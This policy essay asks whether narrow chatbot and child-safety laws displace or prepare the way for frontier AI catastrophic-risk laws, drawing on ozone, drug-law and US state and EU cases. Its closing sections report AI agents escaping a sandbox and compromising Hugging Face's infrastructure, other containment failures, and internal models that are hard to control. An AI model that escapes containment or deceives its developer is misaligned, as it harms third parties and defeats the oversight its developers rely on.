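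- A framework is good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody knows how to measure that risk, so an official who favoured the industry could approve almost anything.

As one partial safeguard, state attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports. Those who did could sue developers for up to $1 million a day per violation of the duties on frameworks, yearly audits and reporting, but they could not issue emergency orders. This arrangement depends on the federal government being willing to use its larger powers and using them well, and it leaves states less able to act if the federal government does nothing.

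Trahan has since proposed "floor preemption" in an outline published on 19 November. Federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, Broadband Breakfast explains. If Congress adopted this, a state could keep a strong audit law whatever the Commerce Department did.

However, someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. Suppose a state gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident to a state office, while the federal law gives them 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The state's deadline is weaker, but its law ensures that a second government hears about the incident. A judge could reasonably decide either way. The outline is also only a proposal, and the bill that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July still has a ceiling.

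### The case for one national standard

A company trains a frontier model once and offers it in every state, so it can't easily follow one safety standard in Utah and another in Ohio. If the model helps someone spread a virus, the virus will also reach states with stricter rules. The federal government knows far more about weapons than any state does, and the Commerce Department already employs AI safety researchers. Fifty states could not all hire people with the same skills, and only a federal agency could order a company to stop using a model nationwide.

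Different state rules can also take up the time of safety staff, who might have to rewrite the same incident report for several states instead of testing models. They would lose little time if states copied one another's laws, and some states are trying to coordinate. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, helps lead a bipartisan task force of younger state lawmakers that works on AI policy.

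There is also a political argument for preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes Obernolte and Trahan's view that AI policy will last only "if it's written by both parties". Obernolte wanted preemption, and a federal audit law without it might have had no Republican sponsor. If so, states would have to give up some power for oversight to increase overall. A floor would take less power from states, but it would also give Republicans less reason to vote for the bill, and President Trump could still veto a bill passed by a Democratic Congress.

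These are good arguments for a federal law with real duties, but they don't support the trade that senators were discussing in June. Axios reported that it paired the three-year block with rules on children, digital copies and age checks. By that account, the trade included no federal duties for frontier developers, so companies would have had no standard for catastrophic risk to meet in any state.

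### Utah's attempt to combine the two

If child safety is popular and even the White House exempts it, a legislator might hope to protect a catastrophic-risk rule by putting it in the same bill as child-safety rules. Fiefia's HB 286 combined the two, though not necessarily for that reason. It covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year.

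These large developers would have had to publish a public safety plan, as well as a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. They would have had to report safety incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the majority leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

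In Utah, the child protection plan and the broader public safety plan failed together, whereas the displacement argument implies that the narrow rule survives and the broader one is lost. Combining the plans did not save the public safety plan, and it may have sunk the child protection plan, which might have passed as a separate bill. That is a reason for anyone who mainly cares about children to keep the two subjects apart.

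A letter from a president of their own party is enough to explain why Utah's senators let HB 286 die, though state senators sometimes drop bills for reasons unrelated to Washington. The sequence of events does not suggest that they thought children were already safe. Republican voters do not seem to have minded the bill. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though primary voters weigh many issues.

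Utah's HB 452, a narrow chatbot law passed in 2025, requires companies to disclose that a mental health chatbot is not a person, and restricts advertising to its users and the sale of their data. That it passed while HB 286 failed fits the idea that narrow rules pass more easily. But HB 452 became law months before the executive order, and before the White House began writing letters like the one to Cullimore. A fairer test would compare HB 286 with a chatbot bill that came before the same senators in the same session.

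Under the FRONTIER Act, states could require the child protection plan in a law like HB 286, but not the public safety plan or the incident reports. The whistleblower clause would probably survive. Under Trahan's floor, Utah could also keep a public safety plan requirement stricter than the federal one. Fiefia will join the state senate in January and could try again, though a federal floor would not stop the White House from sending another letter.

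### A ban and a postponement in Europe

The European Union seems at first to be an example of displacement. In July 2026 it amended its AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and took effect on 2 December. The same law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported when the law came into force.

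But the AI Act's high-risk category covers software for tasks such as choosing job applicants, assessing credit and marking exams, as well as AI in some regulated products. These are not the models that people fear could cause a catastrophe, so most of the postponed duties address common harms. The exceptions include duties for AI that helps run critical infrastructure, where a failure could be very serious.

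The Act regulates the most powerful models separately, as *general-purpose models with systemic risk*. Since August 2025, their developers have had to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The postponement of the high-risk duties did not delay these obligations, which are the closest thing in the Act to catastrophic risk oversight.

The order of events is also evidence against a trade. The European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, largely because the technical standards companies needed for compliance were late. Legislators added the ban after an outcry over sexual images that xAI's chatbot Grok had made of real people. The ban may still have helped the delay pass, since a member of the European Parliament who disliked the delay could tell voters about the ban. Showing a trade would require something like a negotiating record in which a group dropped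 its objection to the delay in return for the ban.

Even then, the deal would have traded one narrow rule for several others. Someone rejected by biased hiring software in early 2027 has a better reason to resent the Omnibus than someone worried about cyberattacks.

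## When narrow rules prepare the way for broader ones

A government that can't yet pass a strict policy may start with a weaker one that makes the strict one easier to pass later. Climate researchers call this *policy sequencing*. It is the most developed version of the claim that narrow AI rules build capacity for broader ones.

Many economists think a carbon price is the cheapest way to cut emissions, yet most governments began with subsidies and technical standards. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017) argue in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* that this order had political advantages in California and the European Union. The early policies made clean technology cheaper and created businesses with an interest in further cuts.

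Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, describe four barriers to strict climate policy: cost, opposition from powerful groups, weak institutions, and the risk that polluters will move somewhere with laxer rules. An early policy prepares the way if it lowers one of these barriers. Policy may then become stricter (*ratcheting up*) or spread to new sectors or subjects (*ratcheting out*).

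In 2000 Germany guaranteed a fixed price for renewable power, which attracted investors and manufacturers from outside the big utilities. They defended the policy, solar panels became much cheaper, and the government raised its renewable target from 20% of electricity by 2020 to at least 80% by 2050. California broadened its climate rules, following a 2002 law on emissions from new cars with a 2006 law that covered most of its economy.

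Policy ratchets up when a stricter chatbot law follows a weak one. To help with catastrophic risk, chatbot laws would have to ratchet out, meaning that they lead to rules on a new subject. This is harder because the new subject may need different experts and supporters.

Early policies can also obstruct broader ones. Subsidies are hard to withdraw once companies depend on them, and Meckling and colleagues warn that a country can get stuck with an expensive policy. Germany paid for its guaranteed prices through a surcharge on electricity bills. The surcharge rose by almost half between 2012 and 2013, causing a public outcry. By 2016 the government had at least partly exempted more than 2,100 companies that together used about a quarter of the country's electricity. In AI, firms that sell audits of crisis protocols might lobby for more such audits and have no interest in tests of hacking ability.

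Pahle and colleagues also say that to prove a sequence worked, a researcher has to identify the barrier, explain how the early policy lowered it, and show that this led to the stricter policy. Otherwise, the stricter policy may have come about for other reasons.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, insulating foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation.

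The first CFC rules dealt with spray cans. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, New York required warning labels, and the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. On 17 March 1978, federal agencies began a national ban, according to EBSCO's *Chlorofluorocarbons Are Banned in the United States*. The ban did not cover refrigerators or foam.

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate the non-aerosol uses of CFCs and eventually ban CFCs altogether, but the proposal stalled. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that public interest and media attention had waned once CFCs were gone from spray cans. DuPont, the leading producer, helped organise a group of producers and users to lobby against the proposal, though Maxwell and Briscoe think the industry hardly needed a lobbying group by then.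 DuPont also stopped funding its research on substitutes. Non-aerosol uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s their growth had more than offset the fall in aerosol use.

This looks much like displacement, but there were other reasons for the delay. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but it cut that estimate to 2–4% in the early 1980s. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, also disliked wider regulation. Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning* blames the administration and industry lobbying for the delay. Either the new estimates or the new administration might have stopped the EPA's plan even if the public had stayed worried.

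In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont supported international limits on CFCs the following year, and in September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to halve CFC production from 1986 levels by 1999, according to Resources for the Future's *Negotiating Agreements on Global Change*.

The aerosol ban may have made DuPont easier to persuade. It left American producers with too many factories and kept CFC prices flat for more than a decade, so DuPont had less profit to defend. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont also had a head start on substitutes. Falkner (2005) recounts in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that the company spent some $70 million on them in the late 1970s, but he attributes that research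 to the scientific controversy, which would have existed without the ban.

National bans also seem to have influenced the negotiations. The United States, Canada and the Scandinavian countries had already restricted aerosols and favoured strict global limits, according to Capital Chemist, a website on chemistry and policy. Most European governments had rejected the American approach, and their producers still sold CFCs for spray cans. But countries that worried more about ozone would probably have favoured strict limits even without national bans.

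The treaty's limits then became stricter. Britain had resisted strong limits in 1987, but its main CFC producer, ICI, invested heavily in substitutes, and by 1990 Britain supported a full phase-out. By 1992 some producers wanted CFCs to disappear sooner because their new factories had too few customers. The political scientist Nina Kelsey calls this kind of feedback a "green spiral", a term that Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) applies to clean energy.

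In 1983 there was good reason to think the aerosol ban had displaced broader regulation of CFCs, but by 1990 there was good reason to think it had helped. Both views could have been right at the time. The temporary delay still mattered, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. A delay would matter more if the harm were a catastrophe that happened before the broader rule was in place.

Public pressure may also matter less than the displacement argument assumes. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that months after the United States signed the Montreal Protocol, fewer than half of Americans expressed serious concern about ozone. Even if a chatbot law calmed voters, a law on frontier AI might still pass with support from experts and some of the industry.

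The comparison with AI is weakest in what the laws regulate. Spray cans and refrigerators contained the same chemicals, so the aerosol ban directly reduced the danger. A chatbot law doesn't reduce a model's hacking skill or make that skill less profitable. The nearest equivalent to DuPont might be a company like Moonshot, which gave up some of its model's hacking ability and could benefit from a law that made its competitors do the same.

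### Three drug laws and two poisonings

American drug law is a better example of a regulator that grew. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act mainly prohibited adulterated drugs and false labels. Makers had to list dangerous ingredients such as alcohol, opium and cocaine, but did not have to test a medicine before selling it. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not forbid false claims that a medicine could cure cancer. Congress banned fraudulent claims the next year, though prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to deceive.

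The 1906 act also led to a clear case of false reassurance. Manufacturers could label a medicine "guaranteed" under the act, which meant only that they vouched for its compliance. Many buyers thought the government had approved it, and officials eventually withdrew the wording.

By 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted a stronger law, and its officials helped draft one. Congress debated versions of it for five years. During that debate, in the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison now used in antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to.

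FDA inspectors tracked down most of the remaining bottles, but their legal grounds for seizing them were narrow. The company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, but it didn't. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to seize it. Congress passed the new law in June 1938, with an added requirement that companies show a new drug was safe before selling it.

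That requirement helped keep thalidomide off the American market. In September 1960 the FDA assigned a new medical officer, Frances Kelsey, to review a company's application to sell the sedative. Under the 1938 law, the drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey repeatedly found the safety data inadequate and sent the application back. By late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it eventually harmed thousands of babies outside the United States. The United States had few cases, some of them caused by samples the company had given doctors for what it called trials.

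Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mostly over high prices. His reform bill was in trouble by the summer of 1962, when the press reported how Kelsey had held up approval of thalidomide. Within months, Congress passed a stronger version. It required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. It did not include Kefauver's proposals on prices and patents.

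Disasters seem to have determined when Congress acted, since both bills had stalled until people heard about the victims. The FDA influenced what Congress did, because its officials had spent decades trying to enforce the 1906 act and knew what was missing from it. Without the 1938 act, Kelsey would have had no application to reject. She had also helped study the 1937 poison as a graduate student in Chicago, so some of her expertise came from the previous disaster.

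It is harder to say whether the 1938 act came sooner because of the 1906 act. Without the 1906 act, the federal government might have had fewer drug inspectors in 1937, but the deaths would still have horrified Congress. The misleading guarantees may also have delayed reform for years. The history supports the narrower claim that an experienced agency can make good use of a disaster, which is little comfort when the law was supposed to prevent that disaster.

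### States with chatbot laws and states with frontier laws

If narrow AI rules prepare the way for frontier laws, states with narrow rules should be more likely to have frontier laws too. The end of 2025 is a good date for the comparison because the president signed his order against state AI laws that December, and federal pressure affected what states did afterwards.

| State | Law on chatbots or AI therapy | Frontier law by the end of 2025 |
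|---|---|---|
| California | October 2025 | September 2025 |
| New York | May 2025 | December 2025 |
| Utah | March 2025 | None |
| Maine | June 2025 | None |
| Nevada | June 2025 | None |
| Illinois | August 2025 | None |
| Oregon | 2026 | None |
| Washington | 2026 | None |

Laws against deepfakes can't explain the pattern, because nearly every state had one by then.

Chatbot laws look more promising, since both states with a frontier law also had one. Suppose that ten states had some law of this kind, to allow for a few with a looser connection to chatbots. If two states had passed frontier laws at random, the chance that both would be among those ten is

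(10 × 9) / (50 × 49) = 3.7%.

So the overlap is probably not a coincidence, but the two kinds of law may share causes. California and New York have large, full-time legislatures with expert staff, and Democrats control both. California is also home to several of the leading AI companies.

The dates don't fit the sequencing theory well either. California's frontier law came before its chatbot law, which Governor Newsom signed on 13 October (Bloomberg Government, *Newsom Signs Bill Imposing Rules on Chatbots*, 2025). The legislature had also passed an earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's chatbot law came before its frontier law, the RAISE Act, but legislators had introduced the RAISE Act two months earlier. Legislators in both states probably didn't get the idea of regulating frontier AI from the chatbot laws.

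Illinois is a useful comparison because it also has a full-time legislature that Democrats control. It banned AI therapy in August 2025 but had no frontier law at the end of the year, so a narrow law is not enough by itself to produce one. The table is also weak evidence that narrow laws displace broader ones. Most states without chatbot laws had no frontier law either, so the states with narrow laws and no frontier law might not have passed one anyway.

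A better test would compare legislators within one state. If members of the committee that worked on a chatbot bill later supported a frontier bill more than similar colleagues did, working on the first bill may have contributed to their support. But legislators who care about AI tend to choose committees that deal with it, which could also explain the difference.

### California's second chatbot law

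California has tightened its chatbot rules quickly. In October 2025, Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations with them. In his veto message, he promised to build on SB 243 the following year.

Legislators introduced two nearly identical bills in 2026, SB 1119 in the Senate and AB 2023 in the Assembly. AB 2023 passed the Assembly 66–8 but went to the Senate's inactive file on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). This mattered little because its sponsors still had SB 1119, which passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, as the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* reports. Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide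 in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

The table compares SB 243 with the June 2026 drafts and the final text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) and GovBuddy's *AB 2023* (2026) set out the drafts, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains the final text.

| | SB 243 | June 2026 drafts | SB 1119 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a child's protections | Users the company knows are minors | Users an age check identifies as children, or everyone | Same as the drafts |
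| Time limits | None, only a reminder every three hours | One hour at a time and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this | Same as the drafts |
| Independent audits | None | Every year | By 2029, then every two years |
| Public information on audits | None | Yearly report from the attorney general | Summaries that companies post |
| Researchers' access to audit data | None | Yes | None |
| Punitive damages for families | No | Yes | No |

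The new law is much stronger than SB 243. A company can no longer avoid its duties by not finding out which users are children. It must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from feigning romantic interest or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation.

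But SB 1119 is weaker than the June drafts, and companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. SB 1119's duty to take "reasonable measures" is also less strict than AB 1064's ban would have been. A company could have broken AB 1064 by offering a chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harm, while under SB 1119 it can argue that it took sensible precautions.

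The transition may even leave children with less protection for six months. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the break reminders. Because the bill sets no delayed date for the deletion, it should take effect by default in January 2027, but the replacement duties don't start until 1 July. Companies will still need a suicide protocol for all users in the meantime, and few are likely to remove the break reminders for only six months.

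So a weak rule did not satisfy California's legislators for long. This is evidence against the idea that one law uses up the will to regulate, at least when the next law concerns the same harm. It is less clear whether SB 243 caused the tightening. To pass Pahle and colleagues' test, SB 243 would have to have lowered the barrier to a stricter law, which in 2025 was the governor's veto. Newsom may have been more comfortable extending a law he had already signed. However, the campaign by Raine's parents for a stricter law could also explain the change, and legislators can't have learned anything from SB 243's reports to the state, because the first aren't due until July 2027.

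Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child-safety groups objected that the legislature should write the rules, and the two dropped the measure. According to the committee analysis, both bills built on the measure's framework. CalChamber (2026) led a coalition of trade groups that opposed AB 2023 unless legislators amended it, but still called the bill a step in the right direction and preferable to a ballot initiative.

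OpenAI supported the final law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). It had already introduced age prediction, so a duty to determine users' ages would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that had done nothing. DuPont was in a similar position in 1986, when it could adapt to regulation and stopped resisting it. OpenAI, a company the law regulates, also helped define what the law would require, which is one of the concerns about legal endogeneity.

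The tightening still concerned only harm to children who use chatbots, so it was ratcheting up, not ratcheting out.

### Which skills and powers an agency can reuse

By January 2028, California's attorney general must open a public channel for complaints about companion chatbots. Officials who run it will learn to sort urgent reports from trivial ones, protect people's privacy and press a company for records, which would also help an office that handles reports about frontier models. But parents can report a chatbot that harmed their child, while only a developer's staff may know that someone stole a model's weights, so frontier oversight depends more on reports from companies and whistleblowers.

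Auditing should transfer fairly well. Under SB 1119, an auditor examines whether a company has policies, follows them and has tested its safeguards. An auditor of a frontier developer would do similar work to check whether the developer follows its safety framework. To judge whether the framework is good enough, the auditor would also need to know what the model could do and how someone might misuse it.

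The audit duty may also have some political value. California dropped yearly audits when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, then accepted less frequent audits for chatbots a year later. A legislator who wants audits of frontier developers can now point to a law that OpenAI supported. An opponent could reply, perhaps successfully, that children deserve special protection.

Technical knowledge also transfers, up to a point. The committee's analysis of SB 1119 explains how developers train a language model, what model weights are and why chatbots flatter their users. Someone who can explain this to legislators is better prepared to work on a frontier bill. Narrow rules add less to legal powers, because California's attorney general could already subpoena companies before either chatbot law existed. The office lacks practice in deciding which documents to request from an AI company.

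Testing for dangerous capabilities is much harder to learn from chatbot work. To find out whether a model can break into a hardened network, testers need skilled hackers, a realistic network and a version of the model without its safeguards. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons requires specialists who know which steps are difficult and can keep the results secret.

Some of that information is classified. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to test its models for information about these weapons. Enforcing chatbot rules well cannot give a state access to the classified information.

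Capacity also takes time to develop. The FDA had 32 years between its first law and its second. SB 1119's first audits aren't due until 2029, while the hacking score of Moonshot's models more than doubled from one version to the next, even after the company tried to limit it. If dangerous capabilities arrive in the next few years, an agency still learning to read audit summaries won't be ready for them.

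### People and groups that have worked on both

Capacity building is supposed to work by giving an existing office new duties, and Utah came closest to doing this with an AI office. In 2024 the state passed a law that required some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office then worked on mental health chatbots, which became the subject of the state's 2025 law. HB 286, which failed, would have sent frontier developers' incident reports to the same office.

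New York's RAISE Act also relies on an existing agency. It puts its oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Since 2017, the department has required them to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline that the act sets for safety incidents at frontier developers. This suggests that experience with incident reporting transfers, but also that a state can get it without a chatbot law, and that rules on banking or computer security may be better preparation.

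In California, the Assembly's privacy committee reviewed SB 53 in 2025 and both chatbot bills in 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs it, was an author of AB 1064 and of Adam's Law. The overlap saves the staff from learning the technology twice, but the same few people have to divide their time. No official could yet have brought useful experience from enforcing California's chatbot reporting rules to frontier oversight, because companies have not filed their first reports.

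The evidence on coalitions is better. Sneha Revanur founded the youth group Encode in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments, often made by algorithms. The group later sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and in 2026 it supported the chatbot bills while asking for stronger versions. Its members moved from a narrow harm to catastrophic risk and kept working on both. But they learned to campaign by opposing a measure that voters rejected, so their experience did not depend on a narrow rule becoming law.

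In December 2025, more than 150 parents wrote to New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, urging her to sign the RAISE Act without changes. Some had lost children and blamed chatbots and social media. New York had passed a chatbot law seven months earlier, but these parents evidently did not think it was enough. Hochul signed the act that month, but only after legislators agreed to weaken it.

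## Whether catastrophic-risk laws are themselves met symbolically

The last premise of the displacement argument is that the lost oversight would have changed developers' behavior. If a chatbot law had kept California from passing SB 53, for example, the state would have lost only what developers do because of SB 53. New York and Illinois now have similar laws, which makes this effect easier to judge.

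### Three laws with the same core

All three laws cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they put most of the duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They also define catastrophic risk by the same threshold, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and the model has to contribute in one of three ways:

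- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by committing a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

This definition would not cover a model that helped with a hundred thousand small frauds, whatever the total losses, because no single incident would be large enough.

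SB 53's central duty is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics that the framework must address, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model.

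New York's law was much stricter when the legislature first passed it. It barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the text with one very close to SB 53. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) sets fines a tenth as large.

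The table shows the main remaining differences. Most of the details on Illinois come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
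| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Special whistleblower protection | For safety staff | None | For safety staff |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The European Union's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Those harms include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The AI Act itself imposes the duty to reduce risks, so a European developer can't escape it by promising little. However, the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to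 show compliance, also relies on frameworks that companies write for themselves.

### How companies' own documents became the law

In May 2024, twenty leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to write and publish safety frameworks. SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory 16 months later. Its opening findings state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as "an industry best practice", and describe the problem as inconsistent and incomplete reporting. New York's law has nearly the same sentence.

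SB 53 also lets companies put the required risk summaries in a system card or model card, which developers were already publishing with their models. A company that already published these cards could therefore meet this requirement without creating a new kind of document.

In Lauren Edelman's account of civil rights law, courts came to accept employers' own practices as compliance over decades, a process she calls legal endogeneity. Legislators wrote the AI industry's practices into the three state laws from the start, though they also added to what the companies had offered. Anthropic had published a template for a transparency law, and CSIS was surprised that it contained no security measures to protect model weights. All three state laws require companies to address such measures.

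Lawyers have begun to fill in the vague parts of these laws, as they did for employers. Illinois requires auditors to assess a company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have enough power. Latham & Watkins suggest that companies could respond with a chief AI safety officer, a board committee on catastrophic risk and written procedures for escalating incidents, none of which the law mentions.

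Kalev and colleagues found that diversity programmes worked best when someone was responsible for progress, and a safety officer who could delay a release might be just as useful. But it is much harder to check whether anyone listens to a safety officer than whether a company has one.

Ordinary politics, rather than endogeneity, explains some of what is missing from these laws. SB 53 gained a requirement for outside evaluations in July 2025 and lost it before final passage, CSIS reports, and New York removed its own after fierce opposition. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. Illinois's audits show that the industry doesn't always win.

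### What a developer can change

Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that can break into a hardened corporate network until outside experts have tested the safeguards. If the company then finds that its new model can do this and that the testing would take three months, it would break the law by releasing the model before the testing is done.

But the company could delete the promise first. Under all three laws, it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either. It might argue that it could release the model before the 30 days were up, while the published framework still contained the promise. A prosecutor could reply that the published version applies until the company replaces it.

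Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes this objection and adds that SB 53 would let a company write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. That may be slightly overstated, since a court could decide that such a document did not address the ten topics, but a company could still say very little about each.

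The laws even give companies a reason to say little, because a developer can be fined for skipping a test it promised to run before every release but can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards". Making promises enforceable may therefore make them vaguer, especially once companies' lawyers start to review them. New York's law offers some protection against this because it requires companies to describe their practices "in detail" and gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules.

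The fines are also small. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the minimum for most of these duties, takes in more than $1 million a day. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have set fines for a first violation at up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training. Still, bad publicity may worry a large developer more than a $1 million fine would, and a public framework makes a broken promise easier to notice.

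None of the three laws limits how capable a model may become. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to build or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but New York's statement mainly has to list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer can train a model much better at hacking than any before it, as long as the developer follows its own framework and files the required documents.

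### An escape that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the sandbox meant to contain them and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI notes that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also announced serious containment failures that summer. Loss of control is one of the dangers SB 53 was supposed to address, but California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

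The text of SB 53 makes this answer unsurprising. Developers have to report only four kinds of incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, outside a test designed to provoke it.

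Agents that break into another company's computers without injuring anyone don't meet the third description. They would meet the second only if the damage passed $1 billion, and the fourth only if they had deceived OpenAI in a sufficiently dangerous way.

At BP's Texas City refinery, the number of leaks gave a better warning of an explosion than the number of injuries did. SB 53 mostly requires companies to report the AI equivalent of explosions, but regulators could also learn a lot from the equivalent of leaks, such as an agent that escapes and does limited damage. New York and Illinois use the same four descriptions of reportable incidents, so their shorter deadlines would not have produced a report about Hugging Face either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, said that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

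Europe has had trouble with its definition of a serious incident. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of open-source software. It also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may partly explain this.

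The companies disclosed the Hugging Face breach publicly even though SB 53 did not require a report. They deserve credit for that, but a company can stop making voluntary disclosures when they become too embarrassing.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well companies have complied in California because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first yearly summary, with companies' names removed, in January 2027, when the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is also due. Until then, an outsider who sees no incident reports can't tell whether nothing happened, companies reported in confidence, or companies failed to report. Wright and colleagues had the same problem with New York City employers that had posted no bias audit.

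### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models are safe to release. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

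Much of SB 53 would not apply to a model that its developer never released. A developer has to publish a report when it "deploys" a model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. A company that decided its model was too dangerous to release would therefore not have to tell the public that the model existed.

SB 53 does cover internal use in other ways. A developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including models that get around its oversight. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, the state has to agree to any other schedule. The developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and SB 53 doesn't give the office power to stop it from using the model.

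Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality, because companies have to file them even when nothing has changed. This is a real danger if nobody at the office has time to ask questions. However, if a company admitted in a summary that a model was hard to control, the state would learn something the public might never hear, though it is less clear what the state could do about it.

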